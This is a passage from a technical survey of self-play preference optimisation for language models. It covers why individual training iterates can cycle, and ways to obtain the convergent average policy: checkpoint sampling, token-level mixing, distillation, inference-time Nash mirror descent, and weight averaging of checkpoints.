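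| any 100-token response, uniform start, vocabulary of 128,000 | 1,176 | 940,000 |

These figures treat the whole response as one choice. For an algorithm that updates each token's probabilities separately, Swamy and colleagues prove a bound of 8H · √(log A / T), where H is the length and A the size of the vocabulary, so the bound grows in proportion to the length rather than its square root. In the 100-token example, it would take about three billion rounds for the bound to fall to 0.05, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1.

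Tens of thousands of rounds are feasible if each round is a single gradient step, but many preference methods generate and label a new dataset every round and run only a few rounds. Liu and colleagues note that the earlier work on INPO, a KL-penalised method of this kind, stopped after three. After three rounds, the bound for the three-response game is 0.86, although no policy in that game has a gap above 0.80. For opponents within divergence 10, the bound is 2.6, which is also uninformative because no gap exceeds one. A short run may well produce a better model, but the convergence theorem wouldn't explain the improvement, and it gives no useful guarantee for the average of the three checkpoints.

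### Methods whose guarantee covers only the average

Several published methods for language models approximate the multiplicative weights update, and they differ mainly in how they avoid computing Zₜ exactly.

Swamy and colleagues' algorithm, SPO, rewards each response with its win rate against the current policy and passes that reward to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. When the whole response counts as one choice, the idealised version is exactly multiplicative weights, and it returns the mixture of all the policies. The practical version approximates the update with a standard method such as PPO and returns the checkpoint that scores best on validation data, a selection rule the theorem doesn't cover.

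*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPPO, which uses regression instead. The model samples responses, a preference model estimates their win rates, and training minimises the squared difference between log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) and η uₜ(y). An exact update would also subtract the normalising term, log Zₜ, but SPPO replaces it with a constant. This constant is η/2 when payoffs are plain win rates, which is equivalent to setting log Zₜ to zero for centred margins. In the first round of the example, this causes an error of only 0.0046. Dropping the term does not stop the spiral, because the network's probabilities must still add up to one, so the network rescales them anyway.

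*RSPO* (2025) describes SPPO as converging to the equilibrium, but that holds only for the average policy. It also warns that nothing keeps the policy near the reference over many rounds, while the preference model may be reliable only on responses that the reference would produce. The preference model in SPPO's experiments had only 0.4 billion parameters.

Iterative IPO avoids Zₜ by working with pairs of responses, y and y′, drawn from the current policy. Let h be the change in log π(y) minus the change in log π(y′). Zₜ is the same for both responses, so it cancels from h. The loss is (h − η/2)² if y wins the comparison and (−h − η/2)² if y′ wins. For one pair alone, the best h is η · (P(y ≻ y′) − ½). A network cannot achieve this for every pair when preferences form a cycle, because h is a difference between two numbers, one per response. The least-squares fit over all pairs gives each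 response its average margin against the current policy, uₜ(y), scaled by η. The minimiser is therefore an exact multiplicative weights step.

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, also works with pairs. Its theoretical form uses a cross-entropy loss, which is smallest when the change in log-probabilities matches the difference between the two responses' win rates against the current policy. A perfect fit is again a multiplicative weights step, and *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists DNO among the methods that converge only on average. However, Wu and colleagues point out that the version Rosset and colleagues trained used the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to winning and losing responses under the Bradley-Terry model. The theorem for DNO's own loss does not apply to that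 version.

Adding a KL penalty keeps the basic update but changes the convergence guarantee. INPO adds a term to the IPO loss that pulls the policy towards a reference policy, and its last policy converges to the regularised equilibrium. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) shows that this update is also equivalent to repeated imitation learning driven by the preference model.

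All these equivalences assume that training solves each round's regression exactly. Chen and colleagues allowed at most ten gradient steps per round when they ran SPPO on randomly generated preference games. Even SPPO's average policy did not converge, despite an extensive search over step sizes, and they suggest that too few gradient steps per round may be the cause.

### Where cycling has appeared

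Liu and colleagues ran several of these algorithms on the three-response game, with η = 0.3 and enough samples per round to make noise negligible. Iterative IPO circled the equilibrium as exact mirror descent did, and SPPO followed a very similar path. Iterative DPO did worse, jumping between policies that each gave one response almost every time. Liu and colleagues explain that each round of DPO settles on a nearly deterministic policy, and the new comparisons then favour whichever response beats that policy's usual one. COMAL, the algorithm they propose as a remedy, converged.

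Swamy and colleagues saw the same cycling when they trained a neural network policy for a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a plane. They designed the preferences as a continuous version of the three-way cycle. A walk loses to walks that end slightly further round the circle, and among walks in the same direction the longer one wins. The equilibrium should spread its endpoints evenly over all directions. During training the robot's endpoint moved in full circles, so it covered the directions on average while each policy favoured one. Neural network policies can therefore cycle as tabular ones do, at least when the preferences are designed to be cyclic.

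Evidence from other small games is less direct. Wang and colleagues report that standard deep reinforcement learning methods end with a poor duality gap in Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. The game adds hidden cards and a sequence of moves, so a poor last policy there could have causes other than the spiral. Chen and colleagues plot the gaps of the last and average policies for mirror descent on games with ten responses and find that they differ starkly. Their runs included a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). In theory, such a penalty makes the last policy converge eventually if the step is small enough, so the plot is better evidence of slow convergence than of an outward spiral.

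Whether a real language model cycles in this way is an open question. The closest test is a run by Liu and colleagues, who trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, with iterative IPO for many more rounds than usual; their longest runs lasted 42 rounds. The model improved quickly at first, then fell behind those trained with the other methods while its responses grew rapidly longer. Liu and colleagues call this instability and do not report a cycle. The best and last checkpoints have identical win rates against three fixed baselines, including 67.33% against the starting model. This suggests that the last checkpoint was also the best, which would be unusual for an outward spiral.

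The run is weak evidence against cycling too. Liu and colleagues do not report whether their judge's preferences over the model's responses contained cycles, and without those the policy would not cycle. The size of the steps is also unclear. Their setting corresponds to η = 500, at which an exact update would multiply the odds of a response by exp(50) for every ten points of extra win rate. Three passes over the data at a low learning rate presumably moved the model much less. Settling the question would take a tournament between widely spaced checkpoints from one long run, to see whether a late checkpoint beats its recent predecessors but loses to a much older one.

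## Building the exact average policy

The convergence guarantee for self-play covers the average policy, which no single network in the run computes. For policies π₀ to π_{T−1}, it is

π̄(y) = (1/T) · Σ πₜ(y)

A developer can sample from the exact average policy directly, compute it token by token, or train a new network to imitate it. A developer can also do without the checkpoints and run the game over a short list of candidate responses each time a prompt arrives.

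The regret proof sums win rates against π₀ through π_{T−1}, so the mixture should include the starting model π₀ but not the final checkpoint π_T. This choice makes little difference when T is large.

### Drawing one checkpoint per response

For each prompt, the server picks one of the T checkpoints uniformly at random and generates the whole response with it. Response y then appears with probability Σ (1/T) · πₜ(y), which is π̄(y) by definition. The method is exact however much the checkpoints differ. All T checkpoints must be available, but the server runs only one of them for each response.

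*Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) uses the same method in poker. It applies the method to counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a family of algorithms whose average strategy converges although the individual strategies typically do not. The program stores one network per iteration, picks one at the start of each game and plays the whole game with it. Steinberger proves that an opponent cannot tell from the play whether the program does this or computes the average strategy at every move. This variant of CFR gives iteration t a weight proportional to t in the average, and the program picks networks with the same weights. A language model developer whose theorem covers a weighted average should likewise sample policies with the weights in the theorem.

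Releasing one randomly drawn checkpoint, by contrast, gives a single iterate rather than the average policy. In the sixty-round run of the three-response game, the checkpoints from rounds 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 have individual duality gaps between 0.23 and 0.38, with a mean of 0.30. Their mixture is roughly (0.30, 0.28, 0.42) and has a gap of about 0.04.

An opponent who commits to a policy before the draw does equally well on average in both cases, but one who knows which checkpoint the developer released can exploit it. Always playing *b* wins 67% of the time against the round-20 checkpoint, (0.67, 0.09, 0.24), but only 45% of the time against the mixture. The best reply to the mixture is *c*, which wins 52% of the time.

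The draw must therefore be fresh each time and unpredictable to opponents. A service that assigns each customer permanently to one checkpoint gives that customer a random iterate, even if the traffic as a whole follows the average policy. The same is true of a service that switches all its traffic to a new checkpoint every morning.

How often the server should draw a checkpoint during a conversation depends on what annotators compared. If they judged one reply at a time, given the conversation so far, each reply is a separate choice and the server should draw again for each one. If they judged whole conversations, a "response" in the theorem is all the model's turns together, so one checkpoint has to generate them all. Suppose one checkpoint asks a clarifying question and then answers in full, while another answers in full at once and then offers refinements. Redrawing between turns could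 produce a clarifying question followed by refinements to an answer the user never received. Neither checkpoint would have generated that conversation, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. An agent that earns one reward for a multi-step task should likewise use one checkpoint throughout.

A developer who saves only some of the checkpoints has to take the cycle into account when choosing them. In the sixty-round run, saving every tenth policy works well. Saving every thirtieth would keep only rounds 0 and 30. The policy happened to favour *b* in both, and their mixture has a gap of 0.27. Evidence from poker is mixed. Steinberger found that keeping a random subset of the networks, with up to 1,000 in storage, made progress level off and oscillate. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which a subset was enough for strong play.

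### Mixing next-token probabilities

Some uses require the average policy's probability for the next token, for example as a training target for another model. An equal-weight mean of the checkpoints' next-token probabilities gives the wrong answer. To find the right weights, let s be the text of the response so far, v a possible next token, and πₜ(s) the probability that checkpoint t begins its response with s. The average policy's probability of v after s is π̄(sv)/π̄(s). Each checkpoint satisfies πₜ(sv) = πₜ(s) · πₜ(v | s), and the factors of 1/T cancel, so

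π̄(v | s) = Σ wₜ(s) · πₜ(v | s), where wₜ(s) = πₜ(s) / Σₖ πₖ(s)

Each checkpoint's weight is proportional to the probability that it would have written the text so far. By Bayes' rule, the weight of checkpoint t is also the probability, given that text, that a server drawing one checkpoint per response had picked t. All the weights start at 1/T. After each token, the server multiplies each checkpoint's weight by the probability the checkpoint gave that token, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

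Kuhn's theorem (1953) shows that such a rewriting exists for any player who remembers all of their own moves. The player can replace any mixture of complete strategies with step-by-step probabilities that lead to the same outcomes. A language model meets this condition as long as its context contains everything it has written. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) gives the formula for these probabilities, with the same weights as above.

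Equal weights can give the wrong result even with two checkpoints and two-token responses. Suppose one checkpoint always writes AA and the other always writes BB, and each would still write its usual letter second if the first token were the other letter. With the correct weights, the BB checkpoint has zero weight after a first token of A, so the second token must be A. With equal weights, the BB checkpoint still has half the weight, so the second token is B with probability 1/2.

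| Response | Average policy | Equal weights at every token |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| AB | 0 | 0.25 |
| BA | 0 | 0.25 |
| BB | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Half of the responses are now ones that neither checkpoint would write. If AA and BB tie with each other and always beat AB and BA, the true average has a gap of zero. The equal-weight version loses 75% of the time to an opponent that always writes AA, so its gap is 0.5. Averaging the logits, the scores from which a network computes its probabilities, is also wrong, because it produces a rescaled geometric mean, which favours tokens to which every checkpoint gives a fairly high probability.

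Real checkpoints overlap more than these two, but small differences add up over a long response. If one checkpoint gives every token 1.1 times the probability that the other does, its weight reaches 87% after 20 tokens. After 100 tokens the odds in its favour are about 14,000 to one. From then on the mixture follows a single checkpoint, as if the server had drawn one at the start. Mixing tokens therefore produces the same distribution of responses as drawing checkpoints, but every checkpoint has to process every token. Steinberger limits the work by storing the running probabilities, so each new move needs only one query per network. An implementation should store their logarithms, because in single precision the probability of a response rounds to zero after about 150 tokens if each token has probability ½.

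Changing the decoding settings can also undo the averaging. Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token, turns any mixture into a single response. If *a*, *b* and *c* are single tokens, greedy decoding from the six-checkpoint mixture always plays *c*, and the gap rises from 0.04 to 0.60. Lower temperatures have a similar but milder effect because they shift probability towards the most likely tokens. The convergence theorem applies to the policies that played the game, so it is safest to sample with the settings used in training.

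### Distilling the average into one model

Distillation trains a single network to imitate the average. The developer repeatedly takes a prompt, draws a checkpoint at random, generates a complete response with it and adds the pair to a dataset. A new network π̂ then trains on this dataset by maximum likelihood, which means raising the probability it gives to the recorded responses. With enough data, the loss per response is

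−Σ π̄(y) log π̂(y) = H(π̄) + KL(π̄‖π̂)

The entropy of the average policy, H(π̄), does not depend on the new network, so the loss is smallest when π̂ equals π̄. There is no need to compute the token weights, because the data already reflect them. In the two-checkpoint example, the dataset contains only AA and BB, so A is always followed by A in the training data.

Many preference methods already produce suitable data. Each round samples responses from the current policy to compare them, so a developer who keeps them all has a sample from the average policy without saving any checkpoints. The dataset needs the same number of responses from every round, including both winning and losing ones. The prompts should also come from the same pool throughout, or the network will learn an average over only part of the run for some kinds of prompt.

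The idea comes from fictitious play, a 1951 method in which each player repeatedly plays the best reply to the opponents' average behaviour so far. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' averages converge to an equilibrium. In a game with many moves, the obvious way to store an average needs a number for every complete plan of play, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations. Heinrich and colleagues instead used supervised learning on sampled games to learn the average. They proved that if whole games are sampled from the past strategies in proportion to their weights, the sampled behaviour matches the average exactly at every decision.

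*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduces Neural Fictitious Self-Play, in which each agent has two neural networks. The first learns a best reply to the other players' past behaviour, and the second, the average network, imitates the agent's own past best replies. The agent stores the examples for imitation in a fixed-size memory using reservoir sampling, which gives every past action the same chance of remaining there. In Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, the average network approached an equilibrium. Replacing the reservoir with a sliding window of recent actions made training diverge.

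That failure was probably worse than a similar mistake would be when distilling a finished run, because the agents in the experiment also trained against the average network. Even so, recent checkpoints alone are a poor sample of a cycle. In the sixty-round run, for example, a mixture of the policies from rounds 40 and 50 has a gap above 0.2.

Brown and colleagues train their average-policy network only once, at the end of the run. For each situation it reaches during training, their program stores the whole vector of action probabilities, not just the action it took. A language model version would record the checkpoint's next-token distribution at each position of its own response. Training on these distributions has the same optimum as training on the sampled tokens, with less noise.

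Steinberger measured the error this extra network adds by building the average in two ways from the same stored networks, once by sampling a network for each game and once by distillation. In a large poker game, the two versions' action probabilities differed by a total of 0.012 at the first decision and 0.175 after five actions. Part of this increase is probably because later situations are rarer in the training data. The version that sampled networks won the matches between them and was harder to exploit in Leduc hold'em, though the difference was smaller in a variant of Leduc with more cards and more betting. Language models have far more capacity than these small poker networks, but they make hundreds of decisions per response.

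### How much distillation can add to the gap

Let δ be the total variation distance between the distilled policy and the average, which is half the sum of |π̂(y) − π̄(y)| over all responses. For any opposing response y,

P(y ≻ π̂) − P(y ≻ π̄) = Σ (π̂(y′) − π̄(y′)) · P(y ≻ y′) ≤ δ

The inequality holds because preferences lie between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest when y always beats the responses that π̂ overproduces and never beats those it underproduces. The best opponent's win rate therefore rises by at most δ, and the duality gap by at most 2δ. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds δ by √(KL/2). Together these give

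gap of π̂ ≤ gap of π̄ + 2√(KL(π̄‖π̂)/2)

A KL divergence of 0.005 per response adds at most 0.1 to the gap. Keeping the divergence that low is hard for long responses, because a response's divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. At 0.001 per token, a 500-token response has a divergence of 0.5. The bound then limits the increase in the gap only to 1, which is uninformative because no policy has a gap above 1. Guaranteeing an increase of at most 0.1 at this length would require a divergence of at most 0.00001 per token.

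The gap can be much smaller than the bound. If distilling the equilibrium (4/11, 3/11, 4/11) produced (0.30, 0.30, 0.40), the KL divergence would be 0.009 and the bound 0.14, but the gap would be only 0.06. With real text, many distillation errors will shift probability between phrasings that annotators like equally well, which hardly affects the gap.

The training loss cannot show how large the divergence is, because it also includes the unknown entropy H(π̄). A developer who still has the checkpoints can estimate the divergence directly by sampling new responses from the average policy and computing the probability of each response under every checkpoint. The mean of a response's probabilities across checkpoints is π̄(y), and the average of log π̄(y) − log π̂(y) over the responses estimates KL(π̄‖π̂). Scoring finished text is much faster than generating it, so the test is practical even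 with many checkpoints.

### Averaging over a list of candidates at inference time

Storing and combining checkpoints is difficult because each is a large network. If the game involves only N candidate responses, a policy is just a list of N probabilities, and averaging thousands of such lists is trivial. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, do this separately for every prompt, without training the language model. Their algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, works as follows:

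1. Sample N responses from a fixed language model.
2. Ask a preference model to compare every pair, which for N = 64 means 2,016 comparisons.
3. Start from the uniform policy over the N responses and play the preference game against itself for T rounds.
4. Return the average of the T policies, from which the server draws its reply.

The game in step 3 uses two lists of probabilities, π and π′. If rₜ(y) is the win rate of response y against πₜ, the updates are

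π′ₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π′ₜ(y) · exp(rₜ(y)/β)

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π′ₜ₊₁(y) · exp(rₜ(y)/β)

The first line is the ordinary multiplicative weights update with step size 1/β. The second line applies the same payoffs again as a prediction of the next round's payoffs. The returned policy is the unweighted mean of π₁ to π_T, so it is an exact average policy for the game over the N candidates.

With β = 2 and T = (2 log N + ½)/ε rounds, no candidate beats the returned policy more than ½ + ε of the time, according to the preference model. For N = 64 and a gap of at most 0.05, this takes 353 rounds, each a small matrix calculation. The bound for ordinary multiplicative weights requires about 3,300 rounds.

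Hosseini and colleagues also prove a guarantee against every possible response, but it is of little use for real text. It bounds the gap by 5εC, where ε is now the preference model's error and C is at least one divided by the probability of the least likely response. With more than 10^510 possible responses, C exceeds 10^510, and the theorem also requires N to be several times larger than C. Even with three equally likely responses and a preference error of 0.05, the bound is 0.75. The guarantee for the N candidates is the one that is useful in practice, but it doesn't account for better responses that the language model didn't sample, or for mistakes in the preference model.

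In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 64 candidates, Hosseini and colleagues used a separate language model to compare the replies with reference answers from each dataset. They also tested Best-of-Nash, which uses linear programming to calculate the equilibrium over the candidates, and a Borda rule, which picks the candidate with the highest average win rate against the others.

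| Dataset | One ordinary sample | Nash Mirror Descent | Best-of-Nash | Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.1% | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 46.7% | 48.8% | 45.7% |

Choosing among 64 candidates clearly helps, but the experiment doesn't show that averaging does. Each dataset contributed only 100 prompts, too few to separate methods that differ by a point or two. The opponent was also a fixed reference answer, and against a fixed answer some single response always does at least as well as any mixture. Measuring the benefit of a mixed policy would require an opponent that adapts to it.

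In the experiment, the Borda winner beat every other candidate in a direct comparison in 73.8% of the sets of 64 candidates, so the equilibrium was that response alone. At most about a quarter of the sets therefore needed a mixture. This proportion depends on the preference model, whose errors could create cycles or hide them.

### Averages of training checkpoints in language models

Liu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that averaging the outputs of several language models would require serving all of them at once, and that they knew of no implementation. This computational objection applies to mixing next-token probabilities. Drawing one checkpoint per response avoids most of it, because only that checkpoint runs while the response is generated.

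Later methods have mostly kept the last policy. The general self-play procedure in *RSPO* returns the last iterate. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* acknowledges that its method has a guarantee for the average policy, while users evaluate the final model. No published work appears to have distilled the average policy of a preference-training run into one language model.

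Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, average in a much looser sense. Their agents write strategies for games and negotiations in plain language, and a language model summarises each agent's past strategies into one text that becomes its final strategy. The method did better than their baselines across 13 scenarios. However, an agent following the summary isn't guaranteed to play each past strategy with the right probability, so the convergence theorem for fictitious play doesn't carry over.

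*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) is the closest practical example of sampling from several checkpoints, though its purpose is different. Li, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning and saved eight checkpoints. At test time they took responses from the checkpoints in turn, starting with the latest. With 64 attempts per problem, this raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by 4 percentage points on the AIME 2025 competition, 13 on AMC and more than 19 on AIME 2024, compared with using only the final checkpoint. Taking the most common answer also worked better with the eight checkpoints than with the final one alone, by 7 to 8 points.

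These gains come from making several attempts at each problem. On a single attempt, a mixture's expected score is the average of its checkpoints' expected scores, as with any fixed reward. Suppose one checkpoint always solves problem P and never Q, and another does the reverse. Either checkpoint alone solves only one of the two problems, however many attempts it makes, while one attempt from each solves both. The experiment shows that a developer can serve a mixture of checkpoints and benefit from it, but it does not test whether the mixture is harder to beat in a preference game.

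Li and colleagues also report that between 6.4% and 56.1% of the questions in a benchmark had a correct answer at some checkpoint but a wrong one at the end. The highest figures come from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with four options. Guessing at eight checkpoints would give at least one correct answer on 90% of its questions, so chance probably accounts for much of the apparent forgetting there. The gains from sampling several checkpoints persisted when the team trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and storing a mixture of these takes much less space.

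## Averaging weights instead of policies

A weight average is a single network, so serving it takes no more compute than serving one checkpoint. Developers routinely merge checkpoints this way at the end of pretraining, so it is an attractive substitute for the average policy in a preference game. The two averages agree closely only when the checkpoints give similar probabilities to the same responses. When training cycles through very different policies, the weight average can be much easier to exploit than the average policy.

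### Uniform, exponential and late-weighted averages

The simplest weight average gives K checkpoints the same weight, 1/K. An exponential moving average (EMA) instead maintains a second copy of the parameters θ during training:

θ̄ₜ = λ · θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) · θₜ

The decay rate λ is slightly below one. Substituting the formula into itself shows that the parameters from j updates ago have weight (1 − λ)λʲ. The effective window is 1/(1 − λ) updates, which is 100 for λ = 0.99. At that setting, the latest 100 updates have 63% of the weight and the latest 300 have 95%. The starting parameters have weight λᵗ after t updates, so an average with λ very close to one changes little in a short run. With λ = 0.999, the starting parameters still have 90% of the weight after 100 updates.

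Late-weighted schemes favour recent checkpoints more strongly. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) defines one in which a checkpoint's weight is proportional to 1 − √age, where age runs from 0 for the newest checkpoint to 1 for the oldest.

The label "1 − √" can also refer to a learning-rate schedule, and a merge that imitates this schedule favours the oldest checkpoints instead. A weight average multiplies each recorded update by the total weight of the checkpoints saved after it. To match the schedule, this factor should drop quickly at first, which requires large weights on the oldest checkpoints. The table gives the weights, in per cent, for six evenly spaced checkpoints.

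| Scheme | Oldest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| EMA with λ = 0.9, rescaled | 13 | 14 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 21 |
| Weight proportional to 1 − √age | 0 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 25 | 44 |
| Imitating a 1 − √ learning-rate decay | 41 | 17 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

### Why a weight average is not the average policy

The difference is clearest in a model with one parameter per response, where π(y) is proportional to exp(θ(y)). Averaging the parameters with weights wₖ multiplies the exponentials together, so after rescaling

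π(y) ∝ Π πₖ(y)^(wₖ)

This is a normalised geometric mean, whereas the average policy is the arithmetic mean, Σ wₖ πₖ(y). Under the arithmetic mean, a response keeps substantial probability if even one checkpoint produces it often, but under the geometric mean, one checkpoint that almost never produces it can remove most of its probability.

Suppose a run of the three-response game spends 4/11 of its time near "always *a*", 3/11 near "always *b*" and 4/11 near "always *c*", and each checkpoint gives a small probability ε to each of the other two responses. The average policy is then almost exactly the equilibrium, (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), but the policy given by the averaged weights depends heavily on ε.

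| ε | Gap of the average policy | Policy from averaged parameters | Its gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.002 | (0.38, 0.25, 0.38) | 0.03 |
| 10⁻⁶ | below 0.001 | (0.44, 0.12, 0.44) | 0.16 |
| 10⁻¹² | below 0.001 | (0.48, 0.04, 0.48) | 0.26 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | (0.50, 0, 0.50) | 0.30 |

The run spends slightly less time near *b* than near the other two responses, and the geometric mean greatly magnifies this difference. As ε shrinks, *b* disappears from the policy, and an opponent who always plays *a* wins 65% of the time. In the sixty-round run the policies stay further from the corners, so the damage is smaller. Averaging the parameters at rounds 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 gives a gap of just under 0.1, compared with 0.04 for the mixture of the same six policies.

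Averaging the parameters gives nearly the same probabilities as averaging the policies when the checkpoints are close together. For example, suppose the scores of two responses differ by 1 on average. If the difference alternates between 0.5 and 1.5, the favoured response has an average probability of 0.72, and the averaged parameters give it 0.73. If the difference alternates between −2 and 4, the average probability is only 0.55, but the averaged parameters still give 0.73.

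Closeness is harder to achieve with long responses, because small differences at each token multiply. Averaging a table of next-token scores also takes a separate geometric mean at every token, so it can produce responses that no checkpoint would generate. Mixing next-token probabilities with equal weights can do the same.

### Deep networks and adapters

In a deep network, the scores are not linear in the parameters, so averaging the weights need not even give a geometric mean of the policies. For example, reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, but averaging the original network's weights with those of the reordered copy mixes unrelated units and can ruin the model.

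Checkpoints from one run rarely have this problem, because each unit tends to keep the role it had at the start. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe the property that makes averaging safe as linear mode connectivity: the loss stays low all along the straight line between two sets of parameters. They also give a bound. If L limits how fast the gradient changes, the loss at the midpoint exceeds the mean of the two losses by at most

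(L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Halving the distance between the checkpoints reduces the bound to a quarter. A low loss at the midpoint shows that the merged model works, but its response probabilities can still differ from those of the mixture.

LoRA adapters add a further complication. They leave a large weight matrix frozen and add the product BA of two thin matrices to it. Averaging the Bs and the As separately does not average the products:

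mean(BₖAₖ) − B̄Ā = mean((Bₖ − B̄)(Aₖ − Ā))

In the simplest case, B and A are single numbers. If one checkpoint has B = A = 1 and another has B = A = −1, each adds 1 to the weight, but averaging B and A separately gives zero for both, which adds nothing. The error is small for neighbouring checkpoints of one run because it is a product of two small deviations. A developer can avoid it by averaging the products BA, or by stacking the factors in one wider adapter. Stacking turns eight adapters of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) into one of rank up to 128. Both methods give the exact average of the weights, but this is still not the average policy.

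### Nash-EMA

Munos and colleagues tested a weight average in a preference game. Their method, Nash-EMA, adapts fictitious play to avoid storing every past policy by training the current policy against a single network whose parameters are an EMA of the past ones. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no guarantee" that this network equals the mixture of past policies, but suggest that it could be a reasonable first-order approximation. If the response probabilities are expanded around the averaged parameters, the terms proportional to the checkpoints' deviations cancel because the deviations average to zero, and the remaining error grows roughly with their square.

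Nash-EMA has no convergence theorem. Munos and colleagues prove one for Nash-MD, which trains against a blend of the current and reference policies, but their theorem assumes a tabular policy.

In the experiment, both methods trained a small model for 10,000 steps to summarise online posts. The two Nash-EMA runs in the final comparison had decay rates of 0.999 and 0.9995, which correspond to averaging windows of 1,000 and 2,000 steps. PaLM 2, a larger language model, judged the last policy and the weight average from each run against the other models. Each figure comes from 2,000 comparisons and has a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

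| Nash-EMA model | Win rate against the reward-model baseline | Against the best Nash-MD model | Against the last policy of the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.999, last policy | 46.8% | 39.1% | – |
| λ = 0.999, weight average | 47.7% | 40.0% | 48.0% |
| λ = 0.9995, last policy | 32.0% | 27.0% | – |
| λ = 0.9995, weight average | 51.0% | 44.7% | 65.9% |

Munos and colleagues conclude that Nash-EMA did worse than both the baseline and the stronger Nash-MD models, and suggest that the first-order approximation may be the cause. The slower weight average tied with the baseline, so their conclusion is slightly too negative in that case. They used the same settings for all the preference-game methods without tuning each one, so the ranking is tentative.

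The slower average beat the last policy of its own run about two thirds of the time, which is the most encouraging result here for weight averaging. It may have done so by cancelling a cycle, smoothing out gradient noise, or staying closer to the starting model. There was no clear difference between the faster average and the last policy of its run. The comparisons are between finished models, not checkpoints from within a run, so they cannot show whether either run cycled. One Nash-MD model beat all thirteen others, so the top model was not part of a cycle.

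### Merging during pretraining

Most of the evidence for weight averaging comes from pretraining, which minimises a fixed loss and has no opponent. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied its effect there in *Extra-Merge*, using checkpoints of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 saved 500 steps apart. The average of two successive checkpoints had a lower loss than either one. They compare the loss to a valley in which the parameters bounce between steep walls while drifting slowly along the floor. Averaging eight checkpoints cancelled most of the bouncing, and the loss then fell steadily from one average to the next. A uniform average had a lower loss than EMAs that gave the newest checkpoint 10% or 20% of the weight.

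At a much larger scale, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes merging checkpoints while pretraining a 120-billion-parameter model on 25 trillion tokens. While the learning rate was constant, the best merge scored 2 to 4 points higher than the latest checkpoint on average across 12 benchmarks. The team chose the best of three merging windows at each point, which probably overstates the merge's advantage a little. The advantage had almost disappeared by the end of the learning-rate decay, which removes much of the same noise as merging.

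The team still chose a merge as its final base model. Merges were also useful during the run for estimating how good the model would be after decay, which normally requires separate training runs with a falling learning rate. *Nemotron 3 Super* estimates that using merges instead could save about 4 trillion tokens of training, or 16% of the pretraining compute. For the later and larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the developers compared many merges, with windows of 125 billion to 1 trillion tokens and with checkpoints in sequential, random and reversed order. They chose one with a 500-billion-token window because it balanced performance on knowledge, mathematics and code.

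Whether merging helps also depends on the run. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a merge of the last six checkpoints, which were only 1.6 billion tokens apart, with more weight on the recent ones. It reports that merging consistently gave a stronger model than any single checkpoint in that window. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, evaluated 22 merges of late checkpoints and found none that was better on every measure. Their best merge raised German accuracy from 80.10% to 80.34% but lowered English accuracy from 77.39% to 77.28%, so they kept the single checkpoint. Its learning rate had already fallen to a hundredth of the peak, which may explain why merging gained so little.

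### Merging during post-training

Post-training methods often use a weight average to guide further training and then release the current policy. *TPMM-DPO* and *GTR-Turbo* both work this way, so their results don't measure how well the average would perform as the released model.

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) merged the policies from earlier rounds of iterative DPO and used the result as the next round's reference policy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for three rounds and randomly flipped 10% of the preference labels. A language-model judge then compared the trained model's responses with those of the model before DPO.

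| Reference policy in rounds 2 and 3 | Win rate after round 3 |
|---|---|
| previous policy (ordinary iterative DPO) | 59.7% |
| uniform merge of past policies | 63.7% |
| merge with learned weights | 68.4% |

Fu and Xue learned the weights by freezing the old policies and adjusting only their shares, so that the merged policy favoured the preferred responses. A bonus for spreading the weight kept the merge from collapsing onto one policy. The learned version used extra preference information, so its advantage over the uniform merge is not due to averaging alone.

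With ordinary iterative DPO, the win rate fell from 61.5% after the second round to 59.7% after the third. This decline came from noisy labels rather than cycling, since with clean labels the win rate rose every round, from 58.2% to 63.9%. After the first round, the labels came from a reward model, whose scores cannot form a preference cycle, and randomly flipping labels adds noise without creating one. The experiment therefore shows that a merged reference can help with noisy labels.

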